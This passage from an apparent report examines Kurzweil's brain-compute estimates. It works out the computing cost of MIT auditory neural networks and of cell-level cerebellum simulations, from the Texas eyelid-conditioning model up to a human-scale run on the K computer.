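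The network lacks some human abilities. It can give only one direction, so when two clicks are far enough apart in time for people to hear both, it picks a point between them. It also cannot turn its head, which people do to tell front from back. The model predicted that some musical instruments would be much harder to locate than others, with typical errors ranging from about 1 to 40 degrees. The pandemic stopped the planned test of this on people, so Francl tried it only on himself, blindfolded in a rotating chair. His 2022 thesis, *Modeling and Evaluating Human Sound Localization in the Natural Environment*, reports a proper experiment with natural sounds. The model was far better than chance at predicting which sounds people locate accurately, but its biases differed from theirs.

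### Blurring the timing of nerve signals

Fibres in the auditory nerve tend to fire at the same point in each cycle of a sound wave. In the mammals physiologists have measured, this phase locking works up to about 3,000 to 5,000 Hz. Saddler and McDermott (2024), in *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal*, tested how much of this precision hearing needs. They simulated 32,000 nerve fibres per ear and trained separate networks with phase locking limited to 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. At the 50 Hz limit, the fibres still indicated how strong each frequency was, but carried almost no information about the timing of individual waves.

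For the main localization test, 11 people sat in front of 95 loudspeakers and reported which one had played a natural sound while nine others played noise. The networks did the same task in a simulation of the room. The networks with limits of 3,000 and 1,000 Hz nearly matched the listeners, except in the loudest noise, where people did better than every network. Saddler and McDermott suspect that the networks sometimes gave the direction of the noise instead of the natural sound.

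Lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz increased the average localization error by 6.4 degrees, with almost all of the increase below 1,000 Hz. The networks with blurred timing also stopped behaving like people. They lost sensitivity to time differences, became better than people at using level differences at low frequencies, and judged horizontal direction from how the outer ear filters sound, which people hardly do.

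Voice recognition suffered about as much. Accuracy at picking the speaker out of 433 voices fell by 10.5 percentage points, mostly between 320 and 50 Hz, while accuracy at picking a word out of 794 fell by only 2.1 points. Across 43 kinds of background noise, the networks accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in human word-recognition scores that any model could explain. Voice scores can't be compared this way because people don't know the voices the networks learned, so Saddler and McDermott tested listeners on celebrity voices and compared the pattern of errors. Shifting a voice's pitch impaired recognition in people and in the networks with good timing, but much less in the 50 Hz network.

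On one measure, though, the networks outperformed people. The 3,000 Hz networks could detect changes of about 20 microseconds in the interaural time difference of pure tones at frequencies up to 2,500 Hz. People start to lose this ability above 1,000 Hz and have lost it completely by about 1,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from the two ears cross several synapses before they meet, and each synapse blurs their timing. Saddler and McDermott therefore rebuilt the networks so that the early layers processed each ear's signal separately and at decreasing time resolution. The rebuilt networks lost the superhuman sensitivity but located natural sounds in noise as well as before.

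Timing also affects compute because finer timing requires processing more samples. These networks received 10,000 samples per second for each channel, and doubling that rate made almost no difference to the results. The earlier estimate for Watts's method used 100,000 samples per second, but a network can evidently detect delays much shorter than the interval between its samples.

### Confidence, attention and everyday sounds

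Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these comparisons beyond accuracy. For *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* (2025), Govindarajan, Alavilli and McDermott built a localization network that outputs a spread of probable directions instead of a single one. They had listeners bet between one and five cents on each of their own answers, and converted the network's spread into bets on the same scale. Across sound types and positions, the network's results correlated with people's at 0.91 for accuracy and 0.94 for bet size. The network was again slightly worse than people in heavy noise.

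In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) used a network to follow one voice among others, the task that Audience's phone chip had addressed. The network receives a sample of the target voice, then a mixture of voices. It amplifies the features in the mixture that were strong in the sample and reports the target's middle word. Its scores were close to those of 195 listeners. Like them, it did worse when the competing talker was the same sex as the target, and it sometimes reported the wrong talker's word, though a little less often than people did.

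Griffith and colleagues also used the network to make predictions about human listeners. Separating two voices vertically helped the network much less than separating them horizontally, and it needed a wider gap for a voice at the side than for one straight ahead. They knew of only mixed results on the first effect and no earlier test of the second. New experiments with 33 and 28 people confirmed both, which is stronger evidence than reproducing well-established effects. However, the listeners improved with practice and eventually outperformed the network, whose weights were fixed.

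Results for everyday sounds are similar. *From sound to source* (Alavilli and McDermott, 2026) reports that networks trained to name sounds in scenes with several sources reached near-human accuracy, and that larger training sets made them match human behaviour and brain responses more closely.

All of these networks come from one laboratory, although many of the human results come from other laboratories. The agreement between networks and listeners covers only the kinds of sound and judgement tested so far. Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, review known failures of neural networks as models of perception. Changes too small for people to notice can alter a network's answer, and an artificial stimulus that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one is often unrecognizable to people. Francl and McDermott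 accept that their networks may have these faults too.

### A network that copies a cochlea

Detailed simulations of the ear are slow, so in 2021 Deepak Baby and colleagues trained a neural network, CoNNear, to imitate one. The simulation calculated how the basilar membrane vibrates at each place along the cochlea in response to recorded speech, and CoNNear learned to predict those vibrations directly from the sound. Unlike the simulation, CoNNear can run in real time. *A convolutional neural-network framework for modelling auditory sensory cells and synapses* extends the method to later stages of the ear and proposes using the output to drive cochlear implants or networks that simulate the brainstem.

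Baby and colleagues tested CoNNear on standard sounds from cochlear research that were absent from its training data, and compared its output with that of the simulation it copies. No listeners did a hearing task for comparison. Because the simulation is based on a theory of the cochlea, CoNNear inherits any mistake in that theory. The test does show that the simulation used far more computation than its output required.

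The timing experiments give some idea of how much cochlear detail matters. Saddler and McDermott repeated them with a much simpler model of the ear, made of ordinary filters followed by a few fixed operations, and got nearly the same results on all three tasks. The clearest exception was the experiment on time differences in pure tones, where thresholds became poor overall.

### What one localization network costs to run

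Saddler and McDermott list the size of every layer in their ten localization networks, which is enough to calculate the running cost. Most of the layers are convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the frequency channels and time steps, and at each position multiplies the inputs under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The number of multiply-and-add steps is

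positions × grid height × grid width × input maps × output maps

where a map is one complete set of values over frequency and time. One second of sound enters the network as 50 frequency channels, 10,000 time steps and 6 maps, one for each of three types of nerve fibre in each ear. Between convolutions the network keeps only the largest value in each small block, so later layers have fewer positions. The cheapest of the ten works out as follows.

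| Layer | Positions | Multiply-adds per position | Multiply-adds per second of sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution 1 | 50 × 10,000 | 2 × 4 × 6 × 32 = 1,536 | 7.7 × 10^8 |
| Convolution 2 | 25 × 5,000 | 2 × 4 × 32 × 32 = 8,192 | 1.0 × 10^9 |
| Convolution 3 | 25 × 1,250 | 3 × 16 × 32 × 64 = 98,304 | 3.1 × 10^9 |
| Convolution 4 | 25 × 625 | 1 × 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 | 2.6 × 10^8 |
| Fully connected | 512 units | about 1,000,000 | 5.1 × 10^8 |
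| Total | | | about 5.6 × 10^9 |

The final layer, which chooses among the 504 directions, adds almost nothing to the total. A multiply-add is two floating-point operations, so this network needs about 1.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process sound in real time. The same calculation gives 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the network that needs the most compute of the ten. More than three quarters of that comes from two layers that apply long grids before the network has reduced its time resolution. The average across the ten networks is 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

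These totals leave out the simulated ear. A simple one with 50 channels per ear would add only about 10^8 operations per second, using the earlier assumption of 20 operations per channel per sample for Watts's cochlea, but the detailed version needs much more computation. The totals also assume one answer per second. To give ten answers per second, the model could reuse most of the convolutions and repeat only the last layers, which would add at most about 10^10 operations per second.

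The average is almost exactly the 10^11 calculations per second that Kurzweil attributes to Watts. This gives that figure some support, because these networks have come close to people in listening tests. About 10^11 operations per second seems to be enough to locate a single sound in noise and echoes, at least under the conditions tested.

The two numbers are close partly by luck, though. The ten networks were the best of 1,500 candidates, and their compute requirements still differ by a factor of fifteen. Those requirements also depend on choices Francl and McDermott made when they set up the search, such as starting every network with 32 maps, and on the memory of their graphics processors.

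The training didn't reward networks for using less computation, either. At the same resolution, the cross-correlation described earlier would need only 50 channels × 141 delays × 10,000 samples × 3 operations, or about 2 × 10^8 per second, some 500 times less than the average network. That method alone probably wouldn't match people, since the standard two-microphone algorithms that Francl and McDermott tried in the conference room did worse than their networks. But the two figures are far apart, and nobody has searched the range between them for the program that passes the human tests with the least computation.

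Recognizing speech takes about as much compute as locating it. The ten networks that Saddler and McDermott trained on words and voices each need roughly 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Griffith and colleagues report only the number of weights in their attention model, 62.6 million. Weight count is a poor guide to compute because a convolution uses each weight many times. For example, the localization network that needs the least compute has about four times as many weights as the one that needs the most.

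### What it costs to train

These estimates of the computation needed to run the networks do not include training. For each example, the training procedure runs the network forwards and then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. This takes about three times as much computation as running the network forwards alone, or about four times with the memory-saving method that Francl and McDermott used. They trained each final network on 1.6 million one-second examples, which took as much computation as running the same network in real time for 74 days.

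The search for good designs took much more computation. Francl and McDermott trained each of the 1,500 candidates on 240,000 examples, which in total took as much computation as running a network of typical size in real time for about 46 years. The training took 2.05 processor-years on a supercomputer's fast processors. Simulating the room acoustics took another four days on about a thousand processor cores. Francl and McDermott point out that the search and the training don't correspond neatly to evolution and individual development, so these totals are not estimates of what it took to produce human hearing.

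### Which part of the brain the network stands for

With Kurzweil's multiplier of a thousand, the ten localization networks would give whole-brain figures from about 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^14. Behavioural tests can't show whether a network does the work of a thousandth of the brain, because a listener's answer depends on everything from the ear to the hand that presses the button. For example, Saddler and McDermott's two designs located natural sounds equally well, even though one combined input from the two ears in its first layer and the other did so only after several stages.

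Comparing a network's internal activity with brain recordings might help show which models resemble the auditory cortex. Tuckute and colleagues used brain scans of 28 people listening to 165 natural sounds. For each small volume of auditory cortex, they fitted a weighted sum of a network layer's outputs to the responses to half of the sounds, then tested the fit on the other half. Most of the 19 trained networks predicted the responses better than a standard hand-built model of the cortex, but some that perform well as engineering products did much worse. Scrambling the weights made every network worse than the standard model, so the match depends on training.

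The best network explained 61 to 88 percent of the variation in six typical patterns of cortical response. A stricter measure compares how similar the responses to each pair of sounds are in the brain and in the network. On that measure, every network fell well short of the agreement between one person's brain responses and those of the other people. Because a weighted sum can ignore features that don't fit, a network can match the cortex well and still contain features that the cortex lacks.

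In most of the networks, middle layers best matched the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first arrive in the cortex, and deeper layers best matched the areas around it. The scans did not cover the brainstem because its responses are hard to measure reliably. *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks* reports correlations between the layers of speech networks and activity from the auditory nerve to the speech cortex.

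*Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates “what” and “where” representations* describes a network that was trained only to locate sounds but also grouped them by type in a middle layer. A localization network could therefore do the work of a few brainstem nuclei or of much of the auditory pathway, including the cortex, and the compute needed to run it would be the same in both cases.

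## The University of Texas simulation of the cerebellum

Kurzweil bases his cerebellar estimate on the Texas program, a cell-level simulation that updates the state of every simulated neuron at each time step. Watts's software and the MIT networks don't represent the brain's individual neurons. Kurzweil makes this distinction in chapter 4 of the 2005 book.

Michael Mauk, Javier Medina and their colleagues at the University of Texas medical school in Houston developed the program during the 1990s. They published its best-known version in two papers in 2000, one in *Nature Neuroscience* and one in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They built it to find out how the cerebellum learns, not to measure how much computing a brain needs.

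### Marr and Albus's theory

The program starts from a theory that David Marr published in 1969 and James Albus reworked in 1971. Anatomists had already established which cells in the cerebellar cortex connect to which, and whether each connection excites or inhibits. According to *Challenging Marr's theory of the cerebellum* (2016), this allowed Marr to describe the wiring statistically and propose a role for each type of cell.

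In the theory, mossy fibres carry the context of a movement, such as a sound or the position of a limb, to granule cells, which recode it in a step called expansion recoding. Granule cells far outnumber mossy fibres, and each responds to its own combination of inputs, so similar contexts become easier to tell apart. For example, if two contexts share 80 percent of their active mossy fibres, and a granule cell fires only when all four of its inputs are active, a cell that fires in the first context has about a 41 percent chance (0.8^4) of firing in the second.

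The Purkinje cell adds up the activity of its granule cells, each multiplied by the strength of its connection:

P = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here g is the activity of a granule cell and w is the strength of its connection. Each time the climbing fibre signals an error, the connections from the active granule cells change a little, so P is different the next time the same context occurs. A Purkinje cell that works this way is much like a perceptron, an early artificial neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. Marr expected the climbing fibre to strengthen the connections, while Albus expected it to weaken them. Experiments by Masao Ito and his colleagues in 1982 supported Albus's prediction.

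Golgi cells receive excitation from granule cells and inhibit them in return. Marr also suggested that this feedback keeps the amount of granule-cell activity steady, which would help keep contexts distinct.

Marr and Albus's theory is still the usual starting point for models of the cerebellum, although experiments have since found plasticity at other synapses and produced some results that don't fit it. The theory also doesn't explain timing. A steady tone provides the same input throughout, so a simple perceptron can't learn to respond 300 milliseconds into the tone and not before.

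### Eyelid conditioning

Mauk's group studied timing with eyelid conditioning. An animal, usually a rabbit, hears a tone and a fixed time later receives a puff of air in the eye. *A spiking network model for passage-of-time representation in the cerebellum* explains that the animal learns to close its eye after a delay that matches the interval between the start of the tone and the puff. According to Kurzweil, this takes one hundred to two hundred pairings of tone and puff. If the tone is then repeated without the puff, the learned blink disappears, which psychologists call extinction.

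This experiment suits a simulation because physiologists have traced the signals involved, and few other behaviours have such a well-mapped path through the brain. *Using a million cell simulation of the cerebellum* (Li, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the evidence that mossy fibres carry the tone to the cerebellum and climbing fibres carry the puff. The command for the learned blink leaves through the anterior interpositus nucleus, one of the deep nuclei beneath the cerebellar cortex. A programmer can therefore feed a simulated cerebellum roughly the signals that a real one receives, and compare its output with the movement of a rabbit's eyelid.

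Some researchers doubted that the memory is in the cerebellum. In 1989 Welsh and Harvey reported that cerebellar lesions also impair the reflex blink to the puff itself. An animal with such a lesion might therefore remember the tone but have trouble moving its eyelid.

### Mauk's version of the theory

Damage to the cerebellar cortex disrupts the timing of a learned blink without eliminating the blink, which depends entirely on output from the deep nuclei. This finding in particular shaped the Texas model. Mauk's group concluded from it that the animal stores what it learns in two places.

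The first place where learning occurs is the connection from granule cells to Purkinje cells, as Marr and Albus had proposed. Purkinje cells inhibit the deep nuclei, and their steady firing normally prevents a blink. When the puff arrives, the climbing fibre weakens the connections from the granule cells that are active at that moment. After enough trials, the Purkinje cells nearly stop firing at that point in the tone, so the deep nuclei can produce a blink.

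The second place where learning occurs is the connection from mossy fibres to the nucleus. In the model, this connection strengthens when the mossy fibre is active while the Purkinje cells are quiet, so the cortex learns first and then trains the nucleus. In 1999, Medina and Mauk compared several possible rules for this synapse and preferred control by the Purkinje cells, because the memory survived the cerebellum's constant background activity better than under the other rules.

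This division of labour explains the lesion result. The strengthened connection to the nucleus provides much of the drive for the blink, and the Purkinje cells delay the blink until the right moment. Without the cortex, the tone drives the nucleus immediately and the blink comes too early.

The remaining problem was how the cortex could keep track of time during a steady tone. Buonomano and Mauk (1994), in *Neural Network Model of the Cerebellum*, proposed that it does so through the Golgi cells. The tone activates some granule cells, which excite some Golgi cells, which inhibit a partly different set of granule cells. This changes which Golgi cells fire, and so on. As a result, a different set of granule cells is active at each moment after the tone starts, even though the input is constant. The cortex stores the interval between the tone and the puff by weakening the connections of the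 granule cells that are active when the puff arrives.

Other models of the period explained timing with delay lines, neurons that respond at different speeds, or neurons that oscillate at different frequencies. Buonomano and Mauk wanted a mechanism that relied only on the cerebellum's known wiring.

### Cells and wiring

The 1994 network has 10,000 granule cells, 900 Golgi cells, 500 mossy fibres and a single Purkinje cell. Each cell's connections can reach only a certain patch of the network, shaped to match the anatomy. The program picks partners from that patch with equal probability until the cell has its set number of inputs. The number of synapses can be calculated from the numbers of cells and inputs.

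| Connection | Calculation | Synapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mossy fibre to granule cell | 10,000 × 3 | 30,000 |
| Golgi cell to granule cell | 10,000 × 3 | 30,000 |
| Granule cell to Golgi cell | 900 × 100 | 90,000 |
| Mossy fibre to Golgi cell | 900 × 20 | 18,000 |
| Granule cell to Purkinje cell | 1 × 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | 178,000 |

The simulation has 450 times too many Golgi cells for its number of granule cells, and these Golgi cells receive 61 percent of all its synapses. Buonomano and Mauk give the biological ratio of granule cells to Golgi cells as about 5,000 to 1, so a faithful patch with 10,000 granule cells would contain two Golgi cells. Two cells could not provide the varied inhibition that the timing mechanism needs. Buonomano and Mauk therefore chose to keep the number of connections per cell within a factor of ten of the real values rather than preserve the ratio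 of cells.

The 2000 version has 12,000 granule cells and adds the deep nucleus, the inferior olive (where the climbing fibres start), and the basket and stellate cells, two kinds of small neuron that inhibit Purkinje cells. Kurzweil puts the total at more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses, which fits the older count plus the added cells.

The simulated Purkinje cells have far too few inputs. Li and colleagues put the real ratio of granule-cell inputs to Purkinje cells at about 80,000 to 1, and the simulation achieved only 1/160 of that, or about 500 to 1. Kurzweil puts the real number at about 200,000, which would make the shortfall larger.

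### The neuron equation

Each simulated neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. It has one voltage, which inputs push up or down and which leaks back toward a resting level. For a granule cell the equation has this form:

dV/dt = g_leak(E_leak − V) + g_exc(E_exc − V) + g_inh(E_inh − V)

Each term pulls the voltage V toward a target E with a strength g, called a conductance. In the 1994 network the targets are −60 millivolts for the leak, 0 for excitation from mossy fibres and −80 for inhibition from Golgi cells. The leak conductance is fixed at 0.07. The other two rise when spikes arrive and then decay:

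dg/dt = s × w × (1 − g) − g/τ

Here, s marks the arrival of a spike, w is the strength of the synapse and τ sets how fast the effect fades, which takes 3 to 5 milliseconds in granule cells. The factor (1 − g) prevents the conductance from rising above 1. The neuron fires when V passes a threshold of −40 millivolts. The threshold then jumps to −35 millivolts, which makes a second spike harder to produce, and falls back within a few milliseconds.

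The Golgi cells strongly control the granule cells. Without inhibition, a granule cell reaches threshold at a steady excitatory conductance of 0.035. One spike from a Golgi cell raises the inhibitory conductance to about 0.15. If it stayed there, the granule cell would need an excitatory conductance of 0.185, more than five times as much.

The simulation treats every cell as a single point, so it leaves out how inputs to a Purkinje cell interact in the cell's enormous branching tree before they reach the cell body. It also uses the threshold rule in place of the channels that open and close with voltage in real neurons. Li and colleagues defend this as efficient, and adequate for studying the network as a whole, since they can tune each type of cell to match its published firing properties.

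### One training trial

Before the tone, 5 percent of the mossy fibres in the 1994 network are active. When this background input first switches on, granule cells fire in a brief burst because they receive very little inhibition from Golgi cells. Feedback from the Golgi cells then holds total granule activity fairly steady. When the tone starts, another 20 percent of the mossy fibres begin to fire 100 times a second. Because the feedback is already working, the number of active granule cells stays roughly constant throughout the tone despite this fivefold increase in input. However, different cells are active from one moment to the next.

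The puff comes at 200 milliseconds. Buonomano and Mauk modelled the climbing fibre's effect without simulating the fibre as a cell. They took the granule cells that had fired at least three times between 200 and 205 milliseconds and set their connections to the Purkinje cell to zero. When they played the tone again without a puff, the Purkinje cell's activity dropped, reaching its lowest point near 200 milliseconds.

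The drop began before the puff, much as a rabbit's eyelid starts to close early. Nobody had programmed this early start, which occurred because the set of active cells changes gradually, so many of the cells that fire at 200 milliseconds are already firing slightly earlier.

The 2000 version replaces the one-step change with gradual learning over many trials and also simulates the blink. Spikes in the climbing fibres gradually weaken active connections, while connections that are active without a climbing-fibre spike grow stronger. As the Purkinje cells learn to pause near the time of the puff, the connections from mossy fibres to the nucleus strengthen. The program adds up the firing of the nucleus cells and uses the total as the eyelid's position.

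The nucleus also inhibits the inferior olive, and this feedback keeps the learning stable. For example, if a climbing-fibre spike weakens an active connection by nine units and activity without a spike strengthens it by one, the connection stops changing when a spike accompanies one activation in ten, because one loss of nine units offsets nine gains of one. When the learned blink is strong, the nucleus inhibits the olive enough to cancel the extra spikes that the puff would cause, so the connections stop changing. If the puffs stop, the same inhibition pushes the spikes below one in ten, so the connections recover and the blink disappears.

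### Comparisons with rabbits

Li and colleagues write that the 12,000-cell simulation reproduced "many (but not all)" features of eyelid conditioning. It learned to blink, and it blinked later when the interval between tone and puff was longer. They compared its learning at different intervals with that of rabbits.

| Interval between tone and puff | Simulation | Rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 milliseconds | No learning | No learning |
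| 250 milliseconds | Reliable, well-timed blinks | Reliable, well-timed blinks |
| 750 milliseconds | Reliable, well-timed blinks | Reliable, well-timed blinks |
| 1,000 milliseconds | Very poor learning | Learn |
| 1,150 milliseconds | Almost no learning | Learn |

The simulation's lower limit on the intervals it can learn is correct, but its upper limit is too low, since rabbits can learn intervals of up to two or three seconds. A later version with a million granule cells did better at 1,000 milliseconds but still failed at 1,150, so the small number of cells explains at most part of the shortfall.

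Noise may be part of the explanation. Buonomano and Mauk made five randomly chosen granule cells, out of 10,000, fire at the wrong moment 150 milliseconds into a tone. Within about 100 milliseconds, the match between the set of active cells and the set from an undisturbed trial fell from 100 percent to between 10 and 15 percent, no better than chance. The active cells then no longer indicated how much time had passed. Buonomano and Mauk called this sensitivity the model's main weakness, since real neurons misfire constantly.

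Stronger connections from mossy fibres to Golgi cells made the 1994 network less sensitive to noise, but they also made the sets of active cells less distinct from one moment to the next. Buonomano and Mauk suggested that the real cerebellum may compromise between these two effects. They also thought that accumulating noise could explain why animals can't learn very long intervals. If so, noise limits both the simulation and rabbits, though the simulation fails at shorter intervals.

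Like rabbits, the simulation stops producing a learned blink when the tone comes alone. Kurzweil reports that deleting part of the simulated network had effects similar to those of lesions in rabbits, and he describes the overall match to human and animal data as "reasonable".

### What the group tuned and what it predicted

Kurzweil notes that the match came "after tuning a variety of parameters". The group based the properties of individual cells on recordings of real cells, which leaves less freedom to fit the behaviour. But Buonomano and Mauk acknowledge that they chose settings that favoured good timing, which may have reduced resistance to noise. The timing survived reasonable changes to most of the connection strengths they examined, so it did not depend on a precise choice of those values.

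Learning, extinction, the effect of the interval and the early blink after damage to the cortex were all well known before the group wrote the program. Mauk's laboratory had reported the early blink in 1993. Reproducing these findings shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but the group could have adjusted the model until it reproduced them.

The predictions are better evidence. In the simulation, training weakens the connections of granule cells that are active near the puff and strengthens those of cells that are active earlier in the tone, which actively suppresses early blinking. One prediction is therefore that damage to part of the cortex should disturb the timing of blinks in a specific and unusual way. Medina and his colleagues made small lesions in the cortex of trained rabbits and found the predicted pattern.

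Medina's (2000) doctoral thesis, *Cerebellar mechanisms for motor learning*, also describes a prediction about relearning. Animals that have lost a learned blink through extinction regain it much faster than they first acquired it. In the simulation, extinction erases the changes in the cortex but leaves some of the stronger connections from mossy fibres to the nucleus, which speed up relearning. Medina confirmed this prediction by temporarily disconnecting the cortex at different stages of extinction and relearning. Without input from the Purkinje cells, any blink to the tone shows what the nucleus has retained.

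The group also tested the idea that inhibition of the olive causes extinction. In 2002 Medina, Nores and Mauk blocked that inhibition in rabbits, and the learned blink persisted after the puffs stopped.

These are real successes, and many brain models have never had a prediction tested. Their main limitation is that the same laboratory built the model, chose the predictions and ran the experiments. The experiments also tested one theory, so they were unlikely to reveal functions of the cerebellum that the theory leaves out.

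The account of timing is still in dispute. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists changing patterns of granule-cell activity as one of several possible timing mechanisms, with support from both models and experiments. It also lists the possibility that Purkinje cells themselves learn when to pause. Johansson, Hesslow and their colleagues reported the most direct evidence for this in 2014. They sent a steady train of pulses through the fibres that lead to the Purkinje cells, bypassing the granule cells' changing patterns, and the Purkinje cells still learned to pause at the right time.

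If rabbits time their blinks in this way, the simulation produces the right behaviour partly by the wrong means. The loop between granule and Golgi cells, which accounts for two thirds of the synapses in the 1994 network, would not be needed for timing. The Purkinje cells would instead need an internal mechanism for measuring time, which a single-point neuron with one voltage doesn't have.

### Abilities that the simulation was never tested on

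According to Li and colleagues, the group had compared its simulations only with eyelid conditioning before the million-cell version, so the 12,000-cell program had not been tested on the cerebellum's other functions. The cerebellum also helps animals reach, walk and keep their balance. It keeps the gaze steady while the head turns and helps the eyes follow a moving target. People with cerebellar damage often have slurred speech, and some have difficulties with planning and language.

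Mauk, Medina and colleagues (2000) argue in *Cerebellar function* that the cerebellum's one function is to use sensory information to adjust a movement in advance, through learning that is specific to a moment in time. They reject the old debate over whether it is for coordination, learning or timing. The wiring of the cerebellar cortex is nearly the same everywhere, so a circuit that can time a blink might also time a step or a reach, given different inputs and outputs.

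This is plausible as a claim about the type of computation, but it is little help in estimating the amount. Learning to blink at a tone involves one simple movement, a steady signal for the tone and a clear error signal when the puff arrives. Catching a ball requires many muscles to act together using visual and body signals that change continuously, and each muscle may have a different error at each moment. The same circuit might handle this with many more granule cells, more complex neurons or connections between modules that blinking doesn't require, but we can't tell which from its success with blinking.

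In a summary of its US government grant on Grantome, the University of Texas group described its long-term goal as understanding the cerebellum well enough to build a simulation "that emulates its function". In chapter 3, Kurzweil treats the simulation as if it had already reached that goal, at least for the small region it covers.

### Checking the figure of 10^8

Kurzweil's figure for the simulation, 10^8 calculations per second, can easily be checked against its design if we know the time step. Li and colleagues give a step of one millisecond for the million-cell version, whose neurons work the same way as those in the smaller version. The 1994 network can't have used a much longer step, because its learning rule looked for cells that fired three times in about five milliseconds. The 2000 version therefore probably updated its cells 1,000 times per simulated second.

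With 300,000 synapses, that makes

3 × 10^5 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 3 × 10^8 synapse updates per second,

which rounds to 10^8 as the nearest power of ten. Kurzweil may well have obtained his figure this way, although he doesn't say so.

An efficient program would not update every synapse, however. The neuron equation adds all inputs of one kind into a single conductance, so a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives. Most of the arithmetic then goes into updating the neurons. For a granule cell, one step takes about 10 operations for the two conductances, 9 for the voltage and 4 for the threshold, or 23 in all:

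12,000 cells × 23 operations × 1,000 steps per second ≈ 2.8 × 10^8 operations per second.

If the average input fires 50 times a second, delivering spikes to the 300,000 synapses adds only another 1.5 × 10^7. If the program instead visits every synapse at every step, the total is about 6 × 10^8. Kurzweil's figure is therefore too low by a factor of three to six, a small error for this kind of estimate.

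This also explains why his estimate of the compute per neuron is so low. The simulation has about 25 synapses per neuron, while Kurzweil's count for the whole brain assumes 1,000. The simulation updates its synapses more often than the 200 times a second he assumes, so the estimate is low because the simulation has fewer synapses and simple neurons.

Li and colleagues also report that the 12,000-cell program took four seconds to simulate five seconds on a high-performance workstation of about 2012. If it used one processor core at 3 × 10^9 cycles per second, it used about 2.4 × 10^9 cycles for each simulated second. That is four to eight times the number of arithmetic operations estimated above, and 24 times Kurzweil's figure. A gap of this size is normal for ordinary code, which uses many cycles for fetching data and for managing loops and other control flow. Someone who measured the computer's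 speed instead of counting the arithmetic operations could have estimated 10^9 for the same program, and so about 10^16 for the whole brain.

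## Larger and more detailed simulations of the cerebellum

Kurzweil wrote that the Texas simulation would not be difficult to enlarge. His extrapolation also depends on the compute per neuron staying about the same as the simulation grows. Mauk's group and a Japanese team have since built much larger simulations of the same general kind. The largest has nearly six million times as many neurons as the original, about as many as a human cerebellum.

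### A million granule cells on a graphics card

Li and colleagues, from Mauk's group, raised the number of granule cells from 12,000 to 1,048,576. They kept the neuron equations and learning rules and mainly changed the wiring. Each of the 32 Purkinje cells now had 32,768 granule-cell inputs, which they estimated was a third of the real number. Each granule cell contacted only one Purkinje cell, one basket cell and one stellate cell. The granule cells therefore made about 3 million output synapses, and their inputs from mossy fibres add at least 2 million.

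A conventional program needed about 600 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. Spreading the work over eight processor cores only doubled the speed, because memory access was the bottleneck. The program stored 128 bytes for each granule cell and accessed all of this data every simulated millisecond, so running in real time would have required moving 128 gigabytes per second.

Graphics cards (GPUs) suit this work because they have fast memory and apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. One card cut the 600 seconds to 30, and a newer card with better-organized code cut them to 9. Li and colleagues estimated that eight next-generation cards could simulate ten million granule cells at half to full real-time speed.

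### From real time to human scale

In 2013 Tadashi Yamazaki and Jun Igarashi published a model with about 100,000 neurons that ran in real time on a GPU. It learned when to swing a bat at a ball. Hausknecht, Li and colleagues call this eye-catching in *Machine Learning Capabilities of a Simulated Cerebellum*, but point out that the task is the same as eyelid conditioning. The model has to learn when to make one movement, but not where or how hard to swing.

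*Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* (Gosui and Yamazaki, 2016) describes a simulation of more than a million neurons that ran in real time on four GPUs. In 2019, Yamazaki and other colleagues simulated a billion neurons, about as many as a cat's cerebellum has, in real time on 1,024 PEZY-SC processors. These Japanese chips have about a thousand small cores each.

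A year later, *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) reported a simulation of 68.6 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. It used 0.8 petabytes of memory and all 82,944 processors of the K computer, formerly Japan's leading supercomputer. Simulating one second of activity took 578 seconds.

Yamaura and colleagues also measured how simulation time changed with the size of the model. They gave each processor one square millimetre of cerebellum and added processors to enlarge the model. One simulated second took 456 seconds on 1,024 processors and 425 on 40,000. Only the full machine was slower, because its processors spent longer exchanging spikes. Processor time per neuron rose by about a quarter over an eightyfold increase in size, which is good support for Kurzweil's assumption within the cerebellum.

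The simulation by Yamaura and colleagues is weaker support for extending the figure to the rest of the brain. The program scales well because most connections in the cerebellar cortex are short, so each processor exchanges spikes only with its neighbours. Yamaura and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on these short connections. The cerebral cortex has many more long-range connections.

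They expected K's successor, Fugaku, to run the model in real time because it would be 100 times as capable. But a machine 100 times as fast would still need nearly six seconds for each simulated second, so the program would also have to become more efficient to run in real time. Fugaku's peak speed turned out to be closer to 50 times K's.

Few people work on simulations of this kind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Apart from the original, every simulation described so far comes from Mauk's group or Yamazaki's, so their agreement on how much compute a neuron requires partly reflects shared modelling habits.

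### The cost per neuron

For the K computer, the cost per neuron is the machine's peak speed, multiplied by the computing time for one simulated second and divided by the number of neurons:

11.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 578 s ÷ 6.86 × 10^10 neurons ≈ 9.5 × 10^7 operations.

This is about 9,500 times the 10^4 calculations per second that Kurzweil allowed for each neuron. For a brain of 10^11 neurons, it would give about 10^19 calculations per second instead of 10^15.

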